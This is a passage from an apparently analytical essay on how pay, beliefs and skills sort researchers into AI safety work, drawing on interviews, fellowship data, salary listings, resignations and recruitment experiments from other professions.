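Gates suspects that many interviewees misunderstood the question and considered whether they were free to take on a project that was close to their existing research and related to alignment as they understood it. Shermohammed and Gates report that almost all of the 13 interested people said they would need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who declined said they had other priorities, interests, skills or positions, that they would want to see examples of the problem in current systems, or that they weren't at the forefront of such research.

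In the Roy model, most of these reasons concern comparative advantage or what it takes to switch fields. These are different, since a computer vision researcher might be excellent at safety work after a year of retraining but unwilling to lose the year. The answers suggest that fit has considerable weight in the entry index, and that some people who accept the arguments stay out because they can't see what they would do.

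The interviews recorded the reasons researchers gave, but didn't measure how much each reason affected their choice of work. Gates conducted every interview and plainly cared about AI risk, so a researcher who privately thought the risk was negligible might well have said it was outside their area as a polite way to decline.

Safety researchers could also be more likely to believe in AI risk because of the subjects they come from. Among interviewees, 18% of those in safety-related subjects such as robustness and interpretability rejected the alignment argument, compared with 30% in reinforcement learning (training systems through trial and error) and 57% in computer vision. If people enter safety work mainly from neighbouring subjects because the move is easy, the field's average risk estimate will be high even if nobody joins out of worry. These groups contained roughly 20 people each, and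 Gates distrusts most of the results for subfields.

Academics were somewhat more willing than industry researchers to take up safety work. The Roy model predicts this if academics have less outside pay to give up, though they may also be freer to change topic. Gates adds that in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, industry researchers were more worried about AI than academics were. Industry researchers may therefore be less willing despite being more worried, which could happen if their better outside pay outweighs the extra worry. But the two findings come from different samples, and Gates found no clear difference in belief between the sectors.

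People inside the field have another explanation for why outsiders stay away. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a report from the safety organisation FAR.AI, draws on 17 interviews with safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked about the field's mistakes, some said it was too insular, put people off with weird or extreme views, and had too little independent thought. If they are right, people avoid the field partly because of who is in it, as in Henry and Sidorov's model. But all the interviewees already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Gates's interviewees mostly gave reasons to do with their own work, perhaps because many of them knew too little about safety researchers to dislike them.

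### Ability and belief

Interviewees who rejected the risk arguments had lower h-indices on average. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) Among 67 people, accepting both arguments had a correlation of 0.37 with working at a higher-ranked university. These results suggest that belief and ability are positively correlated among candidates. Berkson's paradox within the safety field can't explain the pattern, because very few of these people had entered the field.

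If comparative advantage at safety work had the same correlation with belief, the shift in the four-trait model would rise from 1.33 to 1.68 SD, and the field's average risk estimate would rise from 43% to 60% when candidates start from 5%. But an h-index measures success at research in general, so a researcher with a high one is worth more to everybody else as well as to a safety group.

General ability is an absolute advantage, not a comparative one, which could explain why willingness to work on alignment did not differ by h-index. If so, selection doesn't favour general ability, and the link between belief and general ability adds little to the field's average risk estimate. Alternatively, ability may affect entry, but the sample was too small to detect the effect.

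The correlation between belief and university rank may also be due to chance. The analysis included more than 350 correlations between interviewees' backgrounds and their answers, and chance alone would make about 18 of them significant at the 5% level. The actual number was 17 or 26, depending on how the analysts coded subfields. A strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value of about 0.0001, and the p-value for this correlation is 0.002.

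### What interviewees did afterwards

Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees five to six months later, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15%, or 12 people, had taken some new action at work. None of the 12 had said in the interview that they would work on alignment. Seven had said no, and the other five had given no usable answer.

By contrast, none of the 11 interested people who replied had done anything new. If interest made no difference, there would still be about an 8% chance of all seven actions coming from people who had said no. The result is weak evidence that interest discourages action, but it does not support treating stated interest as a measure of the entry index. A new action could also be very small. People were asked only for a yes or no, and Gates notes that it is hard to know what the actions were.

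The reported changes in belief matter for separating selection from learning. If an hour's conversation can change what people think, some candidates' risk estimates will depend on whom they happened to meet before choosing a job. Field's five-minute reading had no detectable effect, but a long discussion with someone who answers objections might work better. Nobody recorded the direction of the changes. A lasting effect was more common among people who had not accepted the alignment argument (about 60%) than among those who had (45%). Some may have become more worried, while others may only have found the subject interesting.

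### Evidence from fellowships

Fellowship applications provide newer evidence about people who want to enter the field. MATS (2026) analysed how it chose among about 2,200 applicants to its summer programme, which pairs around 120 people with research mentors. The score closest to a measure of belief is how well an applicant's ranking of AI risks matches a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors shortlisted 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth on this score and 3.8% in the bottom fifth. Across all applicants, that implies a correlation of about 0.25 between the score and whatever decides selection. This is close to the 0.24 from the survey medians only by coincidence, because the score measures agreement about which risks matter most, not how likely applicants think those risks are.

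Skills predicted who was shortlisted better than agreement about risks did. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* uses a skills score that combines research, technical and soft skills. Among the 791 technical applicants who reached the final stage, a randomly chosen shortlisted applicant had a 68% chance of a higher skills score than one who wasn't shortlisted, and a 61% chance of a higher score for agreement about risks. If the scores are normally distributed, shortlisted applicants were ahead by about 0.65 SD on skills and 0.40 SD on agreement. MATS multiplies the research component of the skills score by 0.6 when an applicant's experience is distant from the projects they applied for. Gates's interviewees wanted work close to what they already did, and the programme favours applicants whose experience is close to its projects.

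These weights are mainly those of MATS and its mentors, and they don't show what made people apply. An applicant who knows the field can also guess which risks the programme wants ranked highest.

Another of MATS's findings may reflect Berkson's paradox. Scores on a coding test predicted admission in three cohorts but barely correlated with mentors' later evaluations, so the analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. But if fellows with weak coding scores got in on other strengths, coding skill could look useless among fellows even if it would help a typical applicant.

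Pay matters less to some of these people. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 programmes, cites a MATS report in which 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Their concern or enthusiasm outweighed a few months' lost pay, although they might not give up pay for a whole career. The auditor argues that such people are also the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so what looks like a programme's effect may be due to selection. None of the 17 programmes has published a comparison of its participants with the applicants it rejected.

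A MATS representative replied that the strongest candidates would presumably take a full-time safety job instead if they had an offer. The self-selection described by the Roy model therefore also happens within safety work. Fellows are the applicants whose other options in safety were worse, and many entrants with excellent options are missing from fellowship data. The audit also cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, and a review that found the field short mainly of mentors and other experienced staff. If junior researchers outnumber the openings, persuading more candidates that the risk is high may only increase the number competing for them.

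Career records can't show how many fellows would have entered the field without help. Chris Clay collected 647 profiles from nine fellowships for *Where do AI safety fellows go?* and estimated that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety. He considers the figure rough and estimates that his data cover only a third to a half of alumni, since he could include only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. People who have left the field have less reason to mention it.

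Fellowships can also build the skills they select for. In a 2025 MATS survey of 123 alumni, the most commonly named benefits were better research or technical skills (32 people) and a stronger CV (30). Alumni who were doing well were probably more likely to respond. Still, if people acquire part of their comparative advantage after deciding to enter the field, a survey of current researchers will exaggerate selection on talent, just as it can exaggerate selection on belief.

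## Pay, job moves and departures in AI since 2025

The pay a researcher gives up, S in the entry condition, is easier to measure than the other traits because employers advertise salaries. It depends heavily on the employer. An engineer who moves from model training to safety research inside a large AI company may take no pay cut, while one who takes a government job in London may lose more than half their salary.

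### Advertised salaries

Anthropic offers research engineers on its London alignment team a base salary of £250,000 to £270,000. Its advertisement for work on its next language models, *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, lists the same range. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, offers £85,000 to £135,000 in *Research Scientist, AISI* and £65,000 to £145,000 in *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. The highest of these government salaries is £105,000 below the bottom of Anthropic's range.

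OpenAI offers $295,000 to $445,000 in San Francisco for research on misalignment. The same range appears in its *Researcher, Agent Post-Training* (2026), a listing for a job making AI agents more capable. OpenAI pays an alignment researcher up to $500,000, while two other jobs in post-training (the later stages of training, which make a raw language model useful) pay $295,000 to $555,000 and $380,000 to $500,000.

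The gap between the tops of the pay ranges is bigger for Anthropic's San Francisco jobs. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), posted in March, offered $350,000 to $500,000. Its *Research Engineer, Knowledge Foundations* (2026), posted in May, offered $350,000 to $850,000 for building the environments in which Anthropic's models learn office work. Anthropic's *Research Engineer*, for a team that scales up pretraining, has the same range as the Knowledge Foundations job.

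Some of that premium probably compensates for worse conditions. In London, where the same pretraining team pays up to £435,000, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* lists five days a week in the office, on-call duty, and some evening and weekend work during launches. Alignment staff need to be in an office only a quarter of the time. The wide pay range may also cover several levels of seniority. An engineer who would get $350,000 on either team gives up no pay by choosing alignment. Only people who could earn near the top of the pretraining range give up a lot.

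This is the compressed pay scale from Borjas's formulas. If salaries are spread evenly across each range on a log scale, the standard deviation of log pay is about 0.10 for Anthropic's alignment job and 0.26 for pretraining. If people chose on pay alone, the alignment team would attract people who were below average at alignment whenever the correlation between the two skills exceeded 0.4. For OpenAI's alignment job and the post-training job that pays up to $555,000, the correlation would have to exceed 0.83. Advertised ranges are a crude guide to how pay varies with skill, but they suggest that companies differ in how much pay a strong engineer loses by moving to safety.

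### What a safety job costs

Suppose an engineer, like the one in the earlier example, thinks her career would remove a millionth of the risk. She values avoiding a catastrophe at $20 trillion, or about $2,500 for each person alive, and would stay in the job for ten years. A millionth of $20 trillion is $20 million, so she accepts if her risk estimate times $20 million exceeds the pay she gives up over the ten years. The table shows the lowest risk estimate at which she would take each safety job. It uses the middle of each salary range, converts pounds at $1.33, and ignores tax.

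| Safety job | Best alternative | Salary given up per year | Break-even risk estimate | Break-even if company shares are worth as much as salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, OpenAI | Agent post-training, OpenAI | $0 | Any above 0% | Any above 0% |
| Alignment, OpenAI | Post-training, OpenAI | $27,500 | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Alignment, Anthropic (London) | Pre-training, Anthropic (London) | £0 | Any above 0% | Any above 0% |
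| Alignment, Anthropic (San Francisco) | Pretraining scaling, Anthropic (San Francisco) | $175,000 | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| Research scientist, AI Security Institute | Pre-training, Anthropic (London) | £150,000 | 10% | 27% |
| Hypothetical nonprofit paying $200,000 | Agent post-training, OpenAI | $170,000 | 8.5% | 27% |

The last column includes shares because both companies add them to the salary. Their advertisements don't give the amounts, so the shares are assumed to be worth as much as the salary. A nonprofit has no shares to offer, so even if one matched OpenAI's $370,000 midpoint, she would give up another $370,000 in equity, and the break-even estimate would be 18.5%. The $20 trillion is also an assumption, and doubling it would halve every figure in the last two columns. British tax would take about half of the £150,000 gap, which would roughly halve the break-even estimate for the Institute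 without shares.

Suppose every candidate shared her values and expectations and differed only in their risk estimates, which had the recent survey's median of 10% and log-odds SD of 1.7. Everyone would be willing to take the London alignment job at Anthropic, so the average estimate among willing candidates would stay at 10%. Only the more worried half would accept the Institute's salary, and their average would be about 30%. With shares included, the average among those who would accept the Institute's salary would be about 50%.

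People differ in much more than their beliefs. If the typical candidate has this engineer's values, but concern and expected effect vary as widely as in the earlier example with log traits, the average for the Institute falls to about 17%, or 19% with shares included. A survey would need about 130 researchers from each kind of employer to have an 80% chance of detecting the predicted difference between 10% and 17%.

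Shares can also sort people by belief even when nobody cares about strangers. Someone who sees a 50% chance of catastrophe before they can sell their shares should value them at half their price, while an optimist should value them at nearly full price. A company that pays largely in equity is therefore more attractive to people who expect AI to go well. This would affect its safety and capability teams alike, and widen the gap between companies and governments. Anthropic's offer to match some of the shares its employees donate could have the opposite effect, because it is worth most to people who want to donate.

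### Who gets the jobs that cost nothing

When a safety job doesn't require a pay cut, employers largely decide who gets it, so their requirements matter. OpenAI doesn't require previous safety or alignment experience for a job training AI agents to behave safely, and it welcomes people who have only recently come to see the subject as important. This opens the job to engineers who would have had no reason to join the field a few years ago. But OpenAI still cares what applicants believe, since the newcomers it describes are already convinced that safety is important.

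Anthropic tells alignment applicants that it wants people who care about the impacts of AI, but it also tells pre-training applicants that people with ambitious goals for AI safety will do well there. If it hires on that basis, and applicants don't just learn to say the right thing, its capability staff will also be unusually worried about AI risk. As with applicants to a training programme, comparing its safety team with the rest of the company would then understate selection on belief.

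Insiders' public statements are consistent with this. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that many people at OpenAI hadn't deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, whereas people at Anthropic understood it well. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him alongside Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. However, one former employee's impression and one manager's lower bound can't replace a survey that compares employers, and Coxon was explaining why he had just resigned.

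Equal pay wouldn't make beliefs about AI risk the same across employers. Somebody who thinks AI companies cause the danger might refuse to work for one at any salary and join a nonprofit or a government institute instead. Coxon describes the opposite reasoning among his former colleagues, who think nobody else will act responsibly and so feel they have to build the technology themselves. A high risk estimate can therefore lead some people to leave a company and others to stay.

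### The largest offers

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was describing a rival's tactics, so the figure deserves some caution, but it still helps show how such offers would affect the field.

If someone would otherwise have given up $1 million over a career to do safety research, such an offer multiplies that sacrifice by about a hundred. In the example with log traits, their chance of entering safety research drops from 1% to about 0.015%.

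These offers barely change the field's average risk estimate unless they are common. If one candidate in a thousand gets one, the typical sacrifice across all candidates rises by half a percent, and the standard deviation of its log rises from 0.70 to about 0.715. The offers could still do real damage if they go to the people who would have been best at safety research, but a survey of beliefs wouldn't detect it.

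Changes in ordinary salaries affect many more people. An older version of Anthropic's San Francisco advertisement for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* gave a salary range of $315,000 to $340,000. By March 2026 the bottom of the range was 11% higher and the top was 47% higher. Competition for researchers may have caused the increase, or Anthropic may have begun advertising junior and senior positions together.

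When companies raise pay equally for safety and capability staff, the pay gap between the two teams stays the same, but the gap between those jobs and work elsewhere grows. The midpoint of Anthropic's alignment range rose by 30%, from $327,500 to $425,000. For a researcher earning $200,000 at the hypothetical nonprofit, the gap to that job would have grown by 76%, from $127,500 to $225,000. If every candidate's sacrifice grew by 76%, the entry share in the log-trait example would fall from 1% to 0.65%, while the shift in average belief would rise only from 1.12 to 1.18 SD. Losing about a third of its entrants would hurt the field if talent is its binding constraint, as people at the 2026 summit thought.

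Higher pay at the companies' safety teams may also draw people from nonprofits and governments without changing the size of the field. The people who stay would be those with the strongest reasons for preferring an independent employer. The average risk estimate at nonprofits and governments could then rise while the average for the whole field stayed the same, so someone who surveyed only nonprofits could wrongly conclude that researchers had become more alarmed.

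### Leaving before the shares vest

Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months. Employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest (become theirs to keep), so he left with none, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* the next day. He had spent three years on pretraining research, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity*. He was therefore a capability researcher, and his departure is not direct evidence about who enters safety research.

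His decision shows that he was willing to give up money for something, but it is hard to say what. The entry condition doesn't explain his decision well. Whatever risk he thought his work added, two more months would have added very little of it, and he could then have resigned with his first shares. Someone who judged the decision only by its effect on the probability of catastrophe would probably have waited, unless they expected some other benefit from leaving early.

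One possible benefit is credibility, since a warning from someone who has just given up money is harder to dismiss as marketing. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from talking up Anthropic's valuation, though he still holds shares in OpenAI and so has a financial interest in the industry. His post had more than 115 million views by the time Mills wrote. He also said that he had at first decided only to leave, because he felt he couldn't be part of the work any longer. That sounds more like a refusal to take part than a calculation about influence, and a person can refuse just as firmly at a risk estimate of 10% as at 60%.

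He may also have valued the money he gave up less than most people would. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and anyone who believes that will discount shares they can't sell until later. His resignation is therefore better evidence that he meant what he said about AI than that he is unusually self-sacrificing, though the OpenAI shares may have made the loss easier to bear.

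Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. They may still have given up more than Coxon did. If a grant vests evenly over four years, somebody who leaves at four months loses all of it and somebody who leaves after two years loses half, but half of a grant that has risen tenfold is worth more than all of one that has barely risen.

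In an earlier case, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He said he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth by refusing. OpenAI later said it would let former employees keep their vested shares. Kokotajlo was willing to give up his shares to be free to speak, which is a different motive from giving up equity to stop contributing to the technology. A count of people who "gave up equity over safety" would group him with Coxon.

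Publicised departures are a biased sample because journalists are far more likely to hear about some resignations than others. Suppose that 5% of the people who leave AI companies do so because they fear a catastrophe, and that the press covers half of them but only 1% of the rest. Fear of catastrophe would then account for about 72% of reported departures. Someone who moves from a safety team to a capability team because the research bored them, or because they now think the danger is overblown, has no reason to announce it. We hear even less about the people who considered resigning and stayed.

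As with researchers who leave other AI work for safety, a few resignations barely change the average belief of those who stay in a large group. The average in a small safety team could change more. If two people left a team of twenty, and their estimates were 2 SD above the average of those who stayed, the team's average would fall by 0.2 SD.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Six weeks before he resigned, Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and Fortune (2026) soon reported more than 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI development, citing a "real risk" that capabilities will advance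 faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

Many signatories did not choose safety jobs. A copy of the list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes at least five people who work on pretraining at OpenAI, as well as recruiters, sales staff and robotics researchers at various companies. We can't tell what share of the signatories do safety research, because many gave no job title or only "member of technical staff", and 267 signed anonymously. But the named jobs show that concern about the pace of AI extends well beyond safety teams.

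Signing the letter doesn't show how concerned someone is, since a person with almost any risk estimate above zero could sign it. The letter calls for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. In the thezvi post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the writer approves of this wording because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose reaction appears in the same post, complains that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or machines replacing humanity.

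The comments people left with their signatures vary just as much. One member of OpenAI's pretraining staff feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. An engineer at Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option of slowing down. A senior scientist at Google worried that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one.

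The share of staff who signed differed a lot between companies. thezvi reproduces a tally by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatories by each company's headcount on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Headcount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure is particularly unreliable because the signatories include people in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, but a headcount of about 10,000 can't cover the whole company.

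These shares probably reflect more than how worried each company's staff are. If willingness to sign is normally distributed with the same spread at each company, the Anthropic and OpenAI shares imply a difference in average willingness of about 0.54 SD. If willingness has a correlation of 0.5 with risk estimates, beliefs alone could explain this only if the companies' average estimates differed by about 1.1 SD, which is as large as the difference between 10% and 41%. That is possible but looks too large. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its founders signed, which probably made signing feel safer and more expected there, and organisers may have reached more people at one company than at another.

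The low overall share doesn't show that the other 96% were unconcerned, either. Some hadn't seen the letter, some dislike petitions, and some may have objected to asking the US government in particular. Another 90 people signed within about a day of publication, so the count was taken while some were still deciding.

The pretraining staff who signed are the most informative group for the Roy model. They are worried enough to sign a public letter, they have skills that safety teams can use, and the advertised salaries suggest that many of them could change teams with little or no loss of pay. If a lack of worry about AI risk were the main reason capability researchers stay out of safety work, we would expect people like this to have moved already. Some may have applied without success, and others may think they can do more good where they are. Many probably prefer their current work or are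 better at it, as Gates's interviewees said of themselves.

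## What studies of other professions show about sorting on pay, motive and belief

Nobody appears to have randomly varied the pay of AI safety jobs to see who applies. Economists have done this with public-service jobs, and also measured applicants' ability and their desire to help others. That desire plays roughly the same role as long-term concern in the entry condition, because it makes people willing to accept lower pay.

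### Three recruitment experiments

In 2011 the Mexican government hired 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) reports that 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites offered 5,000 pesos a month and 41 others offered 3,750. The 2,254 applicants sat a three-hour exam that included an intelligence test and a questionnaire on their motivation for public service.

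Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, varied the advertised career prospects instead of pay when Zambia was recruiting for a new health job in remote villages. Posters in half of 48 districts presented the job as a possible route to becoming a nurse or clinical officer, while posters in the other half presented it as a way to serve the community. Everyone hired then heard about the same career opportunities and trained together for a year, so any later difference in their work should come from who applied, not from what they hoped to gain.

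For *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) worked with BRAC, a large non-governmental organisation, to study part-time health promoters in Uganda, who visit households and sell soap and medicines for a small profit. Some women received leaflets advertising earnings of up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), while other women's leaflets advertised "up to 30,000" or "at least 7,000", according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*.

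| Country | Better reward | Number of applicants | Motivation of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 33% higher pay | 26% more, but possibly by chance | 0.13 SD higher on a public service scale |
| Zambia | Posters about career prospects | No clear change | 0.27 SD lower, but possibly by chance |
| Uganda | Highest advertised earnings instead of lowest | About three per vacancy instead of two | Past health volunteers less likely to apply |

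The Mexican experiment is decent evidence that higher pay didn't do much harm to applicants' motivation, but poor evidence that it improved it. Applicants at the higher-paying sites scored better on the motivation questionnaire, but the share who had done charity work in the past year was almost ten percentage points below the 60% at the other sites. Applicants filled in the questionnaire during an exam for a government job, without knowing whether their answers would count, and a higher salary gives people more reason to seem devoted. Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign of such exaggeration in the way the answers correlated.

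In Zambia, skill rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The estimated fall in motivation was slightly larger but much less certain. The motivation measure combined how closely applicants identified with their community and whether they expected to be living there in five to ten years. An applicant who hopes to become a doctor may therefore score lower because they plan to leave, even if they care just as much about their neighbours.

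### When able people are also motivated

Ability and motivation can be correlated, and that could account for part of the disagreement. Dal Bó and colleagues built a model in which a person takes a public job if its pay plus the value they place on public service exceeds what they could earn elsewhere. Write π for that value and v for outside pay, with standard deviations σπ and σᵥ and a correlation of ρ between them. If both are normally distributed, the difference between applicants' average motivation and the population's has the same sign as

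σπ/σᵥ − ρ.

This is the bracketed term in Borjas's formula for how skilled movers are in their new sector, with motivation in place of skill. As with skill, higher pay lowers applicants' average motivation when the term is positive and raises it when the term is negative.

Suppose motivation varies 0.4 times as much as outside pay, and higher pay doubles the share of people who apply from 10% to 20%. If motivation and outside pay are unrelated, applicants' average motivation falls by 0.13 standard deviations (SD). If their correlation is 0.6, it rises by 0.09 SD. The Mexican result looks like the second case, since applicants at the higher-paying sites had also earned 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs.

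Safety research could resemble the second case only if differences in belief affected the decision less than differences in pay. In the earlier example with log traits, the risk estimate varies about 2.1 times as much as the pay given up. Because no correlation can exceed 1, higher pay would lower the field's average risk estimate even if the best-paid engineers were also the most worried. The same holds for long-term concern, which varies even more in that example. The Mexican job seekers also differed in their earnings, but only 14% had a job when they applied, and few would have been choosing between two well-paid careers.

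The Zambian study is more relevant to people with excellent alternatives. In the model that Ashraf and colleagues use, ability and motivation are unrelated in the population but go together among the ablest applicants, who could earn more elsewhere. Safety researchers' worry and outside pay are linked in the same way, through Berkson's paradox.

The data show the same pattern, though not precisely enough to rule out chance. Among the applicants with the best exam results at each health post, those who had seen the career posters were as motivated as those who had seen the community posters. The gap in motivation appeared only among applicants with weaker results. Hiring panels mostly chose applicants with the best results. Being among the three most skilled applicants raised a person's chance of selection by 15 to 19 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 points for being among the three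 most motivated. The people hired through the career posters were therefore more skilled and about equally motivated. They also made 29% more household visits, and the share of underweight young children fell by 25% in the areas they served.

An AI safety employer that hires the best researchers from a large pool could therefore raise pay without hiring people who care less, even if its average applicant cared less. An employer that struggles to fill its vacancies can't be as selective, so raising pay could lead it to hire people who care less. In Zambia, there were more than seven applicants for each position, and over half of the people with the required education were out of work or in unpaid work. A senior safety researcher is much harder to replace, and perhaps only a few people could do the job and would accept it.

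### What a high salary tells applicants

The Ugandan experiment suggests another reason why better pay can put motivated people off. In a World Bank blog post, Deserranno explains that people who know little about a job use its pay to guess what it is like. They might take high pay as a sign that the work is hard or unpleasant, or that it does less good for others.

To test this, she showed the leaflets to a separate group of 6,845 women and asked half of them what they thought the job involved. About 40% of the comparison group thought earning money took priority over improving the community's health. The leaflet with the highest earnings raised that share by seven percentage points. It also made women who had never volunteered in health more likely to apply, and women who had volunteered less likely to.

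Such a signal can reverse who takes a job. Suppose Alice values the good she would do in a safety job at $100,000 a year and would have to give up $90,000 in pay to take it, while Bob values the good he would do at $5,000 and would have to give up $20,000. Alice accepts and Bob refuses. If the employer raises the salary by $30,000 and their opinion of the work stays the same, both accept. But if the higher salary also makes them think the job does half as much good, Alice refuses, because she would give up $60,000 in pay to do good she now values at $50,000. Bob accepts, because he would now earn $10,000 more than elsewhere. The raise is worth $30,000 to each of them, but their lower opinion of the work reduces the job's value by $50,000 for Alice and only $2,500 for Bob.

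The women recruited with the highest advertised earnings were 14 percentage points (72%) more likely to leave within two years than those recruited with the lowest, which implies rates of about 33% and 19%. They also did fewer checks on mothers before and after birth. Deserranno attributes this to weaker social motivation, but some of the women may have been disappointed by what they earned. Ashraf and colleagues cite the 14-point difference as the effect of an unpleasant surprise about earnings. Such disappointment can't have affected who applied, because the women decided to apply before they had earned anything.

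Deserranno wrote in a World Economic Forum (2015) article that the type and strength of the signal may depend on the job and who is recruiting. At an AI company, a large salary for safety work may lead a worried candidate to suspect that the job mostly helps to sell products. If a government institute raised its pay to the same level, candidates might instead think it had begun to take the subject seriously. Either effect should be strongest among people new to the field, as most of Gates's interviewees were in 2022. Someone who has read a team's papers for years has better evidence of what it does than its salary range.

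Even within public services, recruitment results don't seem to generalise well. In slides titled *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues describe a later experiment with agricultural workers in Sierra Leone. They report that community monitoring and financial incentives both mattered, but that there was "no good news" on recruitment.

### What scientists pay for the freedom to publish

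The pay that people give up is a good measure of motive only if ability is held constant. Scott Stern did this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by surveying biologists who were looking for jobs after postdoctoral research and comparing the offers each of them had received. Some employers let their scientists publish and others didn't.

Suppose a strong biologist is offered $120,000 for a job that doesn't allow publishing and $96,000 for one that does, while a weaker biologist is offered $80,000 and $64,000. If the strong biologist takes the job that allows publishing and the weaker one takes the job that doesn't, a survey of their salaries would show that publishing jobs pay 20% more, even though each biologist was offered 20% less for the job that allows publishing. Comparing offers made to the same person controls for anything about that person that affects all their offers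 equally, including abilities that no survey could measure.

When Stern compared job offers made to the same scientist, the jobs that allowed more science paid roughly 20–25% less. A simple comparison between different scientists hid this gap, because employers who allow publishing also tend to want the best scientists, who are paid more.

An equivalent study in AI would need researchers with offers from both a safety team and a capability team. Salary ranges in job advertisements aren't a substitute, because they don't show what the same person would earn on each team. Suppose a researcher would earn $100,000 a year less in the safety job and expects to stay for ten years. If she takes it, p × V × m must exceed $1 million for her. If she also puts the risk at 10%, then V × m, the value she places on her career's effect if a catastrophe would otherwise be certain, must exceed $10 million.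 Her choice alone doesn't separate p from V × m, so the survey would need a question about her risk estimate.

A pay cut can also be an investment in a later career. Publications help scientists get their next job, and a few years on a respected safety team may do the same for an engineer. The average discount is also a market price, and many people would have accepted a larger pay cut. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach later asked doctoral students how much extra pay they would want in exchange for giving up publishing, and the answers varied widely (*Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists*, 2014). Long-term concern probably varies at least as much, so an average discount for safety work would be a poor guide to what the most committed researchers would accept.

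### Belief among philosophers of religion

Sempere's colleague compared AI safety to Christian apologetics, and the philosophy of religion is an academic field close to that example. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2014) reports a 2009 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers. About 15% of all respondents accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion, who made up roughly one in twenty of the sample.

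If belief in God is normally distributed, and philosophers call themselves theists when their belief exceeds some threshold, selection alone could explain these figures only if belief correlated at about 0.7 with the entry index. Using the recent survey medians, the equivalent correlation for AI safety was 0.24. If belief in AI risk sorted researchers as strongly as belief in God seems to sort philosophers, and 1% of candidates entered, a candidate median of 10% would produce a field average of about 73%. The actual median among leaders of work on existential risk was 25%. The comparison with apologetics therefore gets the direction of the sorting right but greatly exaggerates its strength.

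Specialists' accounts of their own histories make it unlikely that the gap among philosophers comes from studying the arguments. For *Religious Beliefs and Philosophical Views* (2018), Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion about their beliefs and careers. Many had entered the field because of a faith they already held, often to understand it better. Those whose views had changed while doing philosophy had more often moved away from theism than towards it, which suggests that the specialists were even more religious when they started.

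Sorting on belief makes a field's opinion weaker evidence. An atheist who learns that 72% of specialists are theists has little reason to reconsider if nearly all of them were theists before they read the arguments. The changes in their beliefs since then are more informative, and they favour atheism. Likewise, changes in safety researchers' estimates after they began the work would be better evidence about AI risk than their average estimate is.

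The parallel is limited because many people acquire a religion in childhood, before they choose a career, while most people form a view on AI risk as adults, sometimes from the same reading that later leads them to apply for a job. De Cruz also relied on volunteers and their memories. Memory would be a worse problem in a survey that asked safety researchers what risk estimate they held five years ago. People tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, so the survey would understate learning and overstate selection.

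### Following economics students over time

Economics students often behave more selfishly than other students in experiments, and economists have long argued about whether the subject attracts selfish people or makes people selfish. Research on these students uses records of what the same people did each term, so it does not rely on their memories.

At the University of Zurich, students decide every semester whether to give small sums to two funds, one for students in financial need and one for foreign students. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier analyzed these decisions in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (2003). They found that the difference came from who chose economics, because economics students were less generous from the start and studying the subject didn't make them any less generous.

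Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose ran a similar study of student donations at the University of Washington in *Selection or Indoctrination* (2011). They also found that students who gave less were more likely to major in economics, and that economics courses didn't change how much the majors gave. But students from other subjects gave less after taking an economics course. Perhaps the majors already thought like economists, so the courses had less effect on them.

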